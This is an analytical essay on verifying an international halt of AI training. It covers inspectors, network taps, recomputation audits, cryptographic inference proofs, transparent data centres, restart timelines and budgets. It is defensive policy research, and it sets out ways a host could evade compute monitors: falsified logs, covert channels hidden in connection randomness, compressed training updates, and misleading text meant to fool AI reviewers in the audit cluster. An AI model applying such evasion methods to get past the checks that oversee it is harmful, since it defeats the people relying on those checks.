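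According to the article, companies already collect most of this material. Most record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments, so inspectors might need little more than read-only accounts. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what each one is for, while AI agents searched the rest of the records for signs of a violation. The article claims that a slowdown could therefore begin as soon as the two governments wanted it, without any new technology.

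Inspectors with this much access could also enforce finer rules than a limit on the size of training runs. They could test a model before and after further training and forbid its release if it had become much more capable. They could limit how long AI agents work on AI research without supervision, or check that a particular data centre does only inference.

A hundred inspectors at each of ten companies would cost $250 million a year, at $250,000 per inspector. Owners would save far more than that if inference resumed even one month sooner.

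The main weakness is that the host writes the records. An engineer can label a training job as customer service, and the code in the company's files may differ from the code running on its chips. A company that cheated against its own government's wishes would struggle to keep this up, because any employee who noticed could tell an inspector. A government that ordered the deception could have loyal engineers write software that produced a second, consistent set of logs. AI Frontiers compares the task with American and Russian inspectors' visits to count each other's warheads, but those inspectors could look at the warheads themselves, whereas a log is only the host's account of what a chip did.

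Smaller training runs are easier to hide. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes six days on 5,000 H100s, and a few trusted engineers could mislabel that work, but many more people would notice a run the size of Grok 4's.

The host could also make sure the inspected companies comply while it trains models in a secret state laboratory. The article proposes looking for such projects with chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data, but these could easily miss 100,000 chips.

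Inspectors who can read everything will also learn the companies' secrets. The article acknowledges this but argues that little would change, because AI researchers already move between companies, share ideas freely and are easy targets for spies. This argument is fairly persuasive for research ideas but much less so for customers' private conversations. The United States would also reveal more than China while American companies are ahead.

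Whole-lab inspection therefore seems most useful in the first months of a halt that forbids only very large training runs. A stricter halt, or one between governments that expect each other to cheat, would need evidence the host cannot fabricate.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine people with equipment. Drawing on published research and 18 interviews with experts, they describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

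| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make each chip log its own work for confidential analysis | One side distrusts the maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Measure power use to estimate whether the declared work accounts for all computing | Needs unfinished research and separate trusted computers |
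| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for contradictions in what staff say | Some people lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can hardly check the evidence |

If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of catching a particular violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. In practice, several layers could fail together. A government that picked loyal staff would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and a flaw in the trusted computers could spoil the analysis of both taps and sensors. If only three of the six layers were independent, the chance of missing the violation would rise to 12.5%.

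The scheme also covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, so it would not enforce a 16-chip limit. For existing data centres, the most promising technical layers are the two that attach instruments around the AI chips without modifying them.

### From declaration to recomputation

The most detailed plan for such instruments is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI. He presents it as a working draft and asks engineers to point out its mistakes. Its threat model assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together.

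Suppose that a customer asks an AI model to summarise a contract. The system would handle the request like this:

1. The host puts a few hundred chips inside a closed perimeter, so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables.
2. A network tap on each cable copies the request, the summary and everything else that passes. It turns each stretch of data into a hash, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The inspecting party receives only the hashes.
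3. The host keeps the data and a list of what the hashes stand for. The list is its declaration, and one entry might state that certain hashes are an approved model's reply to request 2,048.
4. Later, the inspecting party picks some hashes at random. The host must then feed the matching data into an audit cluster, a small set of isolated computers in its own building.
5. The cluster hashes the data again to check that the host has not changed it. It then runs the declared model on the customer's request and compares the result with the recorded summary.
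6. The cluster checks the work against the agreement, for example by looking up the model on a list of approved ones. Only a short verdict leaves the building.

This would expose secret training in two ways. If the host trained an approved model further and then used the new version, the replies would no longer match the approved model's. If the host trained a separate model, it would have to send the result out through a tapped cable, and the declaration would not explain that traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tap on the outer connection prevents the host from taking away the results of secret work but does not directly prevent the work itself.

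Two further checks would make secret work inside the perimeter harder. In the first, auditors add up the computing that the declared tasks needed and compare it with what the chips could have done. If the tasks would have kept the chips busy for only 60% of the day, the host has to explain the other 40%. In the second, inspectors fill the chips' memory with random data and require the host to return randomly chosen pieces of it within microseconds. A host that was using the memory for something else could not answer in time. The *System Overview* estimates that this check would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a whole group of chips, and hours for its disks.

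The cluster has to repeat only a tiny part of the work, because random sampling works for records as it does for chips. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the inspecting party can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all records are false. At a site with a million H100s, 0.1% of the work is the output of 1,000 chips, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. If 3,000 records pass every day for 29 days, the limit falls to about 0.0034%, or the output of 34 chips, which would need more than two years to reach the same total. These figures assume that every record represents the same amount of computing. If records differ in size, a host could hide one enormous job among millions of small ones, so auditors would have to pick large jobs more often.

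Recomputation must reproduce the original result exactly, which is hard on AI chips because they round every number, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on how the software groups customers' requests. The host would therefore have to record the type of chip, the software version, how the software split the work between chips and the number of requests in each group. Cankaya has shown that exact repetition is possible with Qwen3 4B, a very small model by current standards, using software that he has not yet optimised for speed.

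Even exact recomputation would miss some work that helps a hidden project. An approved model could write millions of solutions to maths problems for a secret site to train on. Every reply would match the recomputation, so auditors would have to consider what the replies were for. The *System Overview* suggests having AI agents read samples inside the audit cluster, but deliberately misleading text might fool them.

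### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

A government could hide a flaw in any chip that it makes or can tamper with. Researchers have demonstrated one that changes only the chemical treatment of the silicon and is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. According to the *System Overview*, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

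Cankaya proposes letting each side use its own equipment and watch what the other side's equipment sends out. The inspecting party supplies the tap, and the host fears that it will transmit more than hashes. A splitter made of two fused glass fibres therefore sends the same light from the tap to both parties. The host also has the original traffic, so it can calculate what the hashes should be and notice any extra data.

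A dishonest tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. To prevent this, the host installs a relay that reads the pulses and sends new ones at its own pace. The inspecting party may then worry that the relay changes the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the relay's output back to the tap for comparison.

The audit cluster also relies on comparison. It contains at least three sets of computers: one the host trusts, one the inspecting party trusts and one from a third party. All the sets receive the same data, and the cluster releases a verdict only if they agree. Each side can use AI chips it distrusts for the heavy arithmetic. A small, simple computer sends the chip the customer's request but not the recorded reply, so a tampered chip has no access to the answer it would have to fake.

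The only parts that both sides must trust are passive ones, such as the splitters and one-way fibres. They contain no processors, so inspectors can examine them under a microscope or take one away for laboratory tests.

The host might also try to smuggle data past the tap. Computers choose certain numbers at random when they open a connection, and a host could replace those numbers with pieces of a secret file. Cankaya and colleagues have specified, but not built, a gateway that overwrites these numbers. If one side chose the replacements, it could hide its own messages in them, so each side's device commits to a random number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

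Some hidden signals would probably still get through. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya roughly estimates that a host could get about 100 bits a second past the taps at a site's outer connection. At that rate, sending out a trillion-byte model would take about 2,500 years, but sending out a one-megabyte file of research results would take less than a day.

### What the taps would cost

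Taps at a site's outer connection are cheap because the text that an AI model produces takes up little space. Cankaya starts with a group of 256 H100s, which can generate about 385,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Each token is sent as about 250 bytes, most of them formatting, so the group sends out roughly 96 megabytes a second. A site with 200,000 chips has about 780 such groups and sends out 600 gigabits a second.

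Real traffic could be much heavier, so Cankaya multiplies this by 100. The site would then need about 150 programmable processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, totalling $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a site of about that size, cost $9.3 billion, so the taps would add less than 0.01%. That covers only materials, and installation, guards, data storage, the audit cluster and shielding against secret radio links would cost extra. The *System Overview* aims to keep the whole system below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

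Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's internal traffic would cost between 0.2% and 1.5% of the site, depending on which cables they covered. For Colossus 1, that would be $19 million to $140 million. The money matters less than the engineering:

- AI chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world, and even short delays slow them down. Taps on those links could record only random samples.
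- Most of this traffic consists of intermediate numbers from the calculation, which mean little without a record of the task they belong to.
- A splitter takes some of the light from an optical cable, and engineers do not yet know whether enough would remain on the fastest links.
- Inside a rack, many connections are copper, which a passive splitter cannot copy. A tap would have to read the signal and send it on again, and Cankaya expects at least a year to pass before manufacturing could begin.
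- Google connects more than 9,000 chips into one pod. If inspectors tapped only the cables between pods, an entire frontier training run could take place without crossing a tap.

Inference needs fewer internal connections than training. The *System Overview* proposes giving each group of a few hundred chips its own perimeter, so that customers' requests never require fast traffic between groups. If inspectors also removed the fast cables between groups, a large training run would have to communicate between them over the tapped connection. An update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take nearly three hours to send at 96 megabytes a second, whereas ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds.

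A determined host could compress the updates. At a hundredfold compression, each would take less than two minutes to send, so the limit would hardly slow down a host that sent one every five minutes. Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model this way. The updates would also fail recomputation, because no approved model would have produced them in reply to a customer. A limit on traffic is therefore useful alongside random checks but would not adequately replace them.

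### False alarms and who decides what they mean

A mismatch can mean that the host cheated, that a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, or that the audit software made a mistake. The *System Overview* distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the host cannot produce the data, or if the data do not match the hash, the host has failed the check. If the recomputed reply differs from the recorded one, someone has to investigate. If the audit computers produce different results, no verdict leaves the building and the discrepancy triggers an investigation.

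Even a low rate of accidental failures would be expensive for hosts. If 300 sites each underwent 3,000 checks a day and one check in 10,000 failed by accident, there would be 90 false alarms a day. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips can earn $100,000 a day. If the treaty required the host to switch off the affected group for a week after each alarm, hosts would lose about $23 billion of revenue a year. If only one check in a million failed by accident, they would lose $230 million a year.

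Inspectors could instead wait for a pattern of alarms. An honest site with the higher fault rate would produce about nine alarms a month, while a site that also falsified one record in 10,000 would produce about 18. An honest site would reach 18 by chance in only about one month out of 200, but among 300 honest sites, one or two would reach it in a typical month. A high count would therefore justify a closer look but would not prove that the host had cheated.

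The system relies on deterrence, which works if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what the host would gain by cheating. A host that can blame every mismatch on a technical fault may never face that penalty, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspecting party treats every fault as a violation. The *System Overview* cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs.

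Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system together, list the faults that occur in honest use, and agree in advance on a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch came from an error or from cheating. He leaves the political content of that procedure open. A reasonable sequence would be to repeat the check on new machines, let neutral experts see more of the data, open the server, and finally switch off the group of chips until someone explains the mismatch.

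The procedure would also have to prevent abuse by either side. A host that expected a damaging verdict could make its own audit computer disagree, so repeated disagreements would have to count against it. The inspecting party could use its computer to cause faults that leak secret information, since each blocked verdict can carry one bit. The treaty would need to limit the number of faults allowed from each side's equipment.

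Somebody would still have to make the final decision. The INF Treaty sent disputes to a commission in which neither government could outvote the other. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, Russia denied it, and the argument continued until the treaty ended in 2019. An AI treaty could give a third country a casting vote, but both sides would have to accept its decision about some of their most valuable data centres.

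### Cryptographic proof instead of an audit cluster

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets a checker confirm that a computation took place as claimed without seeing the private data behind it. With these proofs, the host would not have to let anyone else's computer handle its customers' data. The June 2026 *System Overview* treats them as a possible replacement for the audit cluster, but only later, because they were still expensive.

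In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular AI model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's researchers built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating the reply, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

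With that much overhead, proving every reply would be impractical for the host, but proving a random sample is feasible. One H100 running FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, or roughly 9,300 requests of 1,024 tokens a day, which is three times the 3,000 daily checks in the earlier example. Requests of 100,000 tokens would take at least 15 minutes each, so 3,000 of them a day would occupy about 32 H100s, still a tiny part of a large site. Verifying the proofs takes even less computation. A single processor thread verifies the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 21 seconds, so it could verify 3,000 in under 18 hours.

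The technology has improved quickly. The *System Overview* cites an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model, or fewer than three tokens a second. zkLLM ran on an older chip, so better methods account for only part of the improvement.

FlashProve proves only that a declaration about one reply is true, not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still need taps and an account of the chips' time. It also proves nothing about training, although *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that two research groups are trying to extend such proofs to the amount of computation in a training run.

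The prototype may also contain mistakes. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all match. A host that found a mismatch might be able to prove a false claim. The *System Overview* also points out that such proofs in general work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions, so the calculation in the proof may differ slightly from the one that produced the customer's reply.

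### Two versions of a transparent data centre

A transparent data centre is one built or refitted so that an outside party can establish which chips it holds and what they are computing. Designs differ greatly in how much the outside party sees.

Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre. According to Cankaya and colleagues, its "digital perimeter" would commit the host to a record of the traffic in its cluster. Their own system is a more detailed version of this idea. Both designs are meant to give the other side evidence about the computing without showing it the data.

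The AI Futures Project wants its audited sites to be much more open. Its *AI 2040* presents *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries would take joint control of new chips and locate the existing ones, then send them all to secure data centres that both could audit. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, calls these data centres "whitesites".

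Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and the data centres would need strong protection against hackers. Anyone operating a site that trained AI models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and let someone verify that the site runs the code they claim. Companies would also publish the research behind their models, as Alexander explains in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

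The last rule makes verification easier, because inspectors can read a company's training code more freely if the company has already published its methods. But it requires companies to give up much of what they compete on. The Oxford design would be easier for them to accept, but it needs equipment that can check secret work without leaking it, and much of that equipment does not exist.

The two approaches also differ on enforcement. In *Plan A*, the chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time, with cruder switches until the software is ready. Baker and colleagues advise caution about combining verification with enforcement and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If one government could act alone, it could stop its rival's data centres during a trade dispute, and hackers who stole its key could do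 the same. But requiring both governments to agree would let a host that had broken the treaty veto its own shutdown.

At the end of 2026 the parts of a transparent data centre are at very different stages:

| Part | Stage | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with access to company records | Could start now | Companies already keep the logs, but no rival government has access |
| Network taps | Exist for other uses | Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices to record its traffic |
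| Gateway that removes hidden signals | Design | Researchers at Rice University have built a related device that only one party has to trust |
| Exact recomputation | Prototype | Works on a small open model |
| Audit cluster | Design | Arms-control laboratories have built simpler boxes that measure warheads and reveal only a yes or no |
| Memory checks | Early experiments | First tests of wiping memory |
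| Power sensors that recognise training | Prototype | Tests on a single chip |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | Prototype | FlashProve |
| Remote halt switch in the chip | Design | Ordinary circuit breakers can serve until then |
| Complete transparent data centre | Design | Nothing yet |

Cankaya thinks engineers could build a small demonstration for inference from parts already on sale. It would help show how much of a real data centre's traffic cannot be checked by recomputation, and how much a host could hide in that traffic. He considers this the most important open question about taps at the outer connection.

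## How fast transparent data centres could be built, and at what price

Governments that wanted halted chips back in service quickly could pay for a crash programme. Engineers would finish the monitoring equipment and let hostile experts attack it, and factories would make enough of it. The two sides would agree on a design for the sites, and builders would prepare the halls while both sides watched. Technicians would then connect the chips, and inspectors would certify each site before it restarted.

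Much of this can happen at the same time. Builders can work on the halls while engineers test the monitors, as long as the agreed design shows how much space, power and cooling the monitors need. The chips can return to work at:

restart date = the later of (equipment ready, halls ready) + time to install and certify

Paying builders to finish sooner therefore gains nothing if the halls then stand waiting for monitors.

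### The tasks, and the one that sets the date

According to Cankaya, participants in the first workshop on AI treaty verification mostly agreed on the simplest combination of declarations and monitoring devices worth building. For the network taps, they discussed programmable network cards, which are easier to use in experiments, and FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer sets after manufacture), which are more secure. A team that started with the cards would have a demonstration sooner but would have to repeat much of its testing if it later switched to FPGAs.

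Attack-testing has no natural end, because a failed attack doesn't show that the next one will fail too. But two teams working separately can estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. The number remaining is probably higher, since teams with similar training look in similar places. A government may also keep its best discovery secret to use it later.

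The devices should be quick to manufacture. On the illustrative total of 40 gigawatts, a quarter of the world's AI capacity is 10 gigawatts, or 7.7 million H100s, which would form about 30,000 groups of 256 chips. Each side would supply one device per group, for a total of about 60,000, a modest order for an electronics factory. Each side would also want to take some of the other's devices apart to check for alterations. As with missing chips, if 1% had been altered, a random sample of 300 would probably include at least one altered device, though the examiners would still have to recognise it.

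The two sides may find it harder to agree on the design. Data centres that must withstand the best state hackers should encrypt the traffic between their machines, but encryption makes it hard to check tapped traffic against the work the host declares. Participants at Cankaya's workshop identified this conflict and discussed ways around it. The two sides would also have to agree on who supplies each device, who may repair it, and what happens when it fails.

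Joint supervision of building work has a discouraging precedent. The United States began building a new embassy in Moscow in 1979 with Soviet workers and concrete, and stopped in 1985 after finding listening devices cast into the structure. The building opened in 2000, after American workers had replaced its top floors. In a data centre, the concern would be hidden data cables. Inspectors would have to watch the floors and walls being built, because checking the finished building against its plans would not reveal a cable inside a concrete slab.

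Certification could take a few weeks if many teams worked in parallel. Besides counting the chips, inspectors could ask the host to try to cheat. If the host runs 29 forbidden jobs as a test and the monitors detect all of them, the inspecting party can be 95% confident that the monitors detect at least nine in ten jobs of that kind. The result would not cover methods left out of the test, and a host that meant to cheat later would leave out its best one.

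Attack-testing is the task most likely to determine when the work finishes, especially on the Chinese side. China would want its own engineers to build and attack the equipment, but Cankaya describes a treaty-oriented verification community in mainland China as "essentially nonexistent". If Chinese engineers started only when negotiations did, American data centres might have to stay closed until those engineers finished.

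### How quickly companies build now

Companies have recently built very large AI sites in one or two years:

| Site | Starting point | Time until first chips ran | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | Disused factory, announced June 2024 | 3 months, with 100,000 chips | $9.3 billion for 200,000 chips and their site |
| Abilene, Texas | Open land, work began June 2024 | 15 months, for two of eight buildings | $15 billion for all eight, without chips |
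| New Carlisle, Indiana | Farmland, announced April 2024 | 18 months | $35 billion at 1.1 gigawatts |

xAI says that it built Colossus in 122 days, a count that begins before the announcement, and doubled the number of chips in another 92. It saved time by taking over an existing building and hiring gas turbines and mobile cooling units instead of waiting for permanent ones. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that only 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. Connecting chips is therefore quick if a company has power, a hall and enough technicians.

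The New Carlisle site took about 26 months from announcement to reach 1.1 gigawatts. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the first gigawatt sites would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. These times exclude sites that never started because no electricity was available. In 2024 the power company in northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, warned developers that connecting a large one could take up to seven years.

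Electrical equipment is scarce too. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American demand for large transformers exceeded supply by 30%, and that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for delivery. By the end of that year GE Vernova had sold nearly all the gas turbines it could make up to 2028. In January 2026 the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors estimated that the American construction industry needed 349,000 more workers that year. Electricians are particularly hard to replace because they train for four or five years.

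A full shutdown would change which of these things are scarce. Millions of chips, normally the most expensive part of a data centre, would be idle, as would each halted site's substation, transformers, cooling equipment and power connection. If the agreement also stopped companies from building new AI sites, it would free builders and equipment already on order. But the programme would have to compete for electricians if construction of ordinary data centres, factories and power stations continued, and a shutdown would not supply monitors that both sides trusted.

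### Refitting, rebuilding or starting on empty land

The quickest building work is a refit, which leaves the chips in place. Technicians divide the hall into groups of a few hundred chips, remove the fast cables between groups, fit the taps and build a locked room for the audit cluster. If six people needed two days for each group, refitting 10 gigawatts of capacity would take 360,000 person-days, and about 4,100 technicians could finish the work in four months.

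The halls were not designed for inspection, however, so a hidden cable is easier to miss. Their cable trays are crowded, and some halls also hold ordinary servers that need to keep running. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, recommends that designers of future AI data centres treat verifiability as a security goal from the start. The paper proposes linking the signed reports that chips and servers can already give about themselves with tamper-evident cameras and entry records, so that outsiders could check the whole site. No such building exists, but it makes sense to plan these features before construction.

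New halls on the land of halted sites could have these features and still use the old power connection. Based on Abilene, the first could be ready about 15 months after work began. Building them would take far more people than a refit. More than 6,000 workers were on site at Abilene for a project of 1.2 gigawatts, so 10 gigawatts at the same pace would need about 50,000. Construction lorries would also enter and leave a site full of sealed chips every day, so inspectors would need a separate fence and gate around the old halls. If the transformers had been removed under the treaty to slow a restart, they would first have to be returned.

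Building on empty land is the slowest option, because a shutdown frees power only at the old sites. Some governments might choose it anyway for strategic reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants some new data centres to be in third countries where, if the agreement collapsed, a rival could destroy them without attacking its opponent's territory. His examples in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* are American sites in Mongolia and Chinese sites in Canada. Mongolia's power system has a capacity of only a gigawatt or two, so a large site there would need its own power station.

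The table below counts the months from signing to restart. It assumes six months for the two sides to agree on a design, then four months to refit existing halls, 15 to build new ones on a halted site, or 36 to build them on empty land. Installation and certification take the last three months.

| Route | Equipment ready in 15 months | In 30 months | In 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit halted halls | 18 | 33 | 63 |
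| New halls on halted sites | 24 | 33 | 63 |
| New halls on empty land | 45 | 45 | 63 |

If the monitoring equipment takes 30 months, builders have time to put up new halls on halted sites without delaying the restart. Refitting existing halls is faster only if the equipment arrives sooner, but it needs fewer builders and much less money either way.

### Published estimates for the equipment

The shortest published estimate for the monitoring technology is one to two years, from Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*. It applies to the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which both governments want the system to work and the United States makes only good decisions. The table's figures of 15 and 30 months add three months of manufacturing to the low estimate and six to the high one. Alexander had recently recommended grants to organisations developing the technology, so he knows the projects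 but also has a reason to be optimistic about them.

Harack and colleagues estimate a few years of serious effort, based on pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification is. "A few years" could mean either the 30 months or the 60 months in the table. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates were as high as five years for some tamper-evident equipment.

These forecasts, like the treaty proposals, come partly from the same circle of people, and the forecasters agree partly because they have talked to one another. Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project attended Cankaya's workshop, and the project's verification plan links to Cankaya's report on the workshop.

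David (in Somerville) wrote in a summary on 1 December 2026 that the tools for verifying a slowdown are not ready to deploy. He thinks bringing them closer to readiness would make a treaty cheaper and more likely. He recommends that newcomers choose Tom Milton's 80,000 Hours interview on the technology, from 23 October, over his own summary.

Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, agrees that the technology is missing but expects governments to have much less time to develop it. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, he calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to agree on an emergency stop after an AI accident that kills a great many people, and says the United States could not then be confident that China had stopped. If he is right, governments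 would not have months of negotiation in which to develop the equipment, and the chips would stay off until it was ready.

### Who does the work now

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, started the 40-person workshop. Afterwards, Cankaya called the field tiny and short of talent and money. According to Cankaya, participants came from the institute, the hardware-security company TamperSec, Forall R&D, the research programme MATS and the AI Futures Project, among others. Several of them also wrote the proposals that the equipment is meant to implement.

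Two other non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, hosted the larger meeting of May 2026 alongside an established academic conference on computer security. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, its sessions ranged from cryptographic proofs to sensors, so many of the 100-plus participants surely work on treaties only occasionally or not at all. In August, Perrigo (2026) still wrote of "a small group of engineers" in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*.

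No total seems to exist for the funding of work on treaty verification. If 100 people worked on it full-time, at $250,000 each per year, they would cost $25 million a year. The true headcount is probably lower, though laboratory equipment could add a good deal to the total. Most of the money appears to come from charitable donors. Fist and colleagues want the American government to help speed up development of the technology.

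Finding people with the right skills is easier than finding the money. Cankaya's list includes network engineers, cryptographers, FPGA specialists and people who build equipment for high-frequency trading, where firms already process market data within microseconds. A halt would also leave many of the engineers who build AI clusters without their usual work, and some of them know how a company could hide a computing job from a monitor.

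Companies might pay for part of the development if the equipment could also be sold commercially. A firm that rents an AI model over the internet cannot easily tell whether the supplier has replaced it with a cheaper one, and Cankaya suggests selling such firms proof of which model answered. A commercial product would give engineers practice and create a supply chain. But it would not need to withstand attacks by a government that controlled the building, so most of the attack-testing would still have to be done.

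### A budget for 10 gigawatts

Ten gigawatts would restore a quarter of the illustrative 40 gigawatts. Anthropic spent a somewhat larger share of its computing bill, a third, on serving users. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the halted data centres that this capacity came from cost $350 billion. Leaving them idle costs $70 billion a year, or $5.8 billion a month.

Kokotajlo expects the monitoring hardware to cost a few billion dollars at first, adding between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. At 1%, the hardware for 10 gigawatts would cost $3.5 billion. Development would cost another $2 billion if the United States and China each employed 1,000 engineers for 30 months, at $400,000 a year per engineer, including their equipment.

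The cost of the building work depends on whether existing data centres are refitted or new ones are built. A refit at $1,000 per working day would cost $360 million, and audit rooms, fences and cameras at 100 sites would cost another $1 billion. New buildings cost about $11 billion per gigawatt of site power without the chips, according to Epoch AI's figures. Abilene's $15 billion for 1.2 gigawatts, or $12.5 billion per gigawatt, is close to that. The budget assumes that reusing an old site's power connection and electrical equipment cuts the cost of a new building by a quarter.

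| Item | Refit | New halls on halted sites | New halls on empty land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and attack-testing | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Monitoring equipment | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Building work | $1.4 billion | $82 billion | $110 billion |
| Moving and reconnecting chips | None | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Extra inspectors for certification | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
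| **Programme total** | **$7 billion** | **$88 billion** | **$117 billion** |
| Idle cost until restart, if equipment takes 30 months | $193 billion | $193 billion | $263 billion |

The refit would pay for itself if it brought the restart forward by five or six weeks. Even if the monitors cost 10% of the data centres' value instead of 1%, the most that Cankaya's *System Overview* allows, the programme would cost $39 billion, less than the cost of leaving the data centres idle for seven months. On these figures, new halls would be worth their price only if the inspecting party refused to trust any refitted building, or if the old halls were in places where neither side wanted large numbers of chips.

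The idle cost assumes a five-year life for the chips, so it may be too high for a worldwide halt. Even so, the equipment for a refit would cost only a small fraction of the idle cost.

Because idleness would cost $5.8 billion a month, it would also make sense to start manufacturing the monitors before engineers had finished testing them. In 2020 the American government similarly paid companies to produce COVID-19 vaccines while the trials were still running. If the tests revealed a flaw that made every monitor useless, replacing them all would cost $3.5 billion, about as much as 18 days of idleness.

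Governments could spend the $2 billion for development before reaching any agreement. If this shortened a future halt by a year for 10 gigawatts of data centres, it would save $70 billion, so the spending would be worthwhile if the chance of such a halt were above about 3%. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. This is only a rough comparison, because the group advocates Plan A and the plan is not a full shutdown.

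### Long testing and early restarts

The history of equipment for checking nuclear weapons is the strongest reason to doubt a schedule of one or two years. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began developing instruments to confirm certain properties of weapons plutonium without revealing secret details. They built and demonstrated prototypes, but the joint work ended in 2002 and the governments never deployed the system. AI monitors would have a similar task, but their electronics would be more complicated and an opponent would have much more to gain from attacking them successfully.

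However, the nuclear project had little money and no urgent deadline, while each month of a shutdown would cost billions of dollars. More money can pay for more attack teams and prototypes, but it helps less with a flaw that one government may know about for five years before anyone else thinks of it.

Before engineers had settled all this, technicians could restart the chips in small, separate groups and store the fast cables between groups outside the host's control. At 40% of peak throughput, a group of 256 H100s would take 113 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 155 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. Monthly visits, cameras and inspectors with access to the company's records would then provide some protection even if every electronic monitor failed. Many AI models can run on far fewer than 256 chips, so the groups could still serve customers.

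The danger grows with the number of groups. Two gigawatts is about 1.5 million H100s, which could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in under ten days if the host secretly reconnected them all. Refitting the cables would take weeks and be hard to hide from a camera. The host might also try to use the groups together over the slower connections that carry customers' requests, so early versions of the taps would have to detect that. A treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow fewer early restarts than one that forbade only the largest runs, because four groups used together could reach that ceiling within a month.

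If inspectors allowed 2 gigawatts to restart after six months, another 4 after 18 months and the last 4 after 33 months, owners would save about $66 billion, roughly a third of the idle cost of keeping all 10 off for the full 33 months. The monitors would also run on real customers' traffic for more than two years before the largest sites depended on them, which would reveal many of the ordinary faults that could otherwise look like cheating.

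The American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory began in this way, with simple measuring equipment, although the treaty also entitled them to X-ray missile containers leaving the factory. The two governments argued over the X-ray machine for more than a year, and it was not ready until early 1990. In March of that year the Soviet side sent out three missiles without letting the Americans scan them. Diplomats had to settle how the machine could be used, but the treaty survived the dispute.
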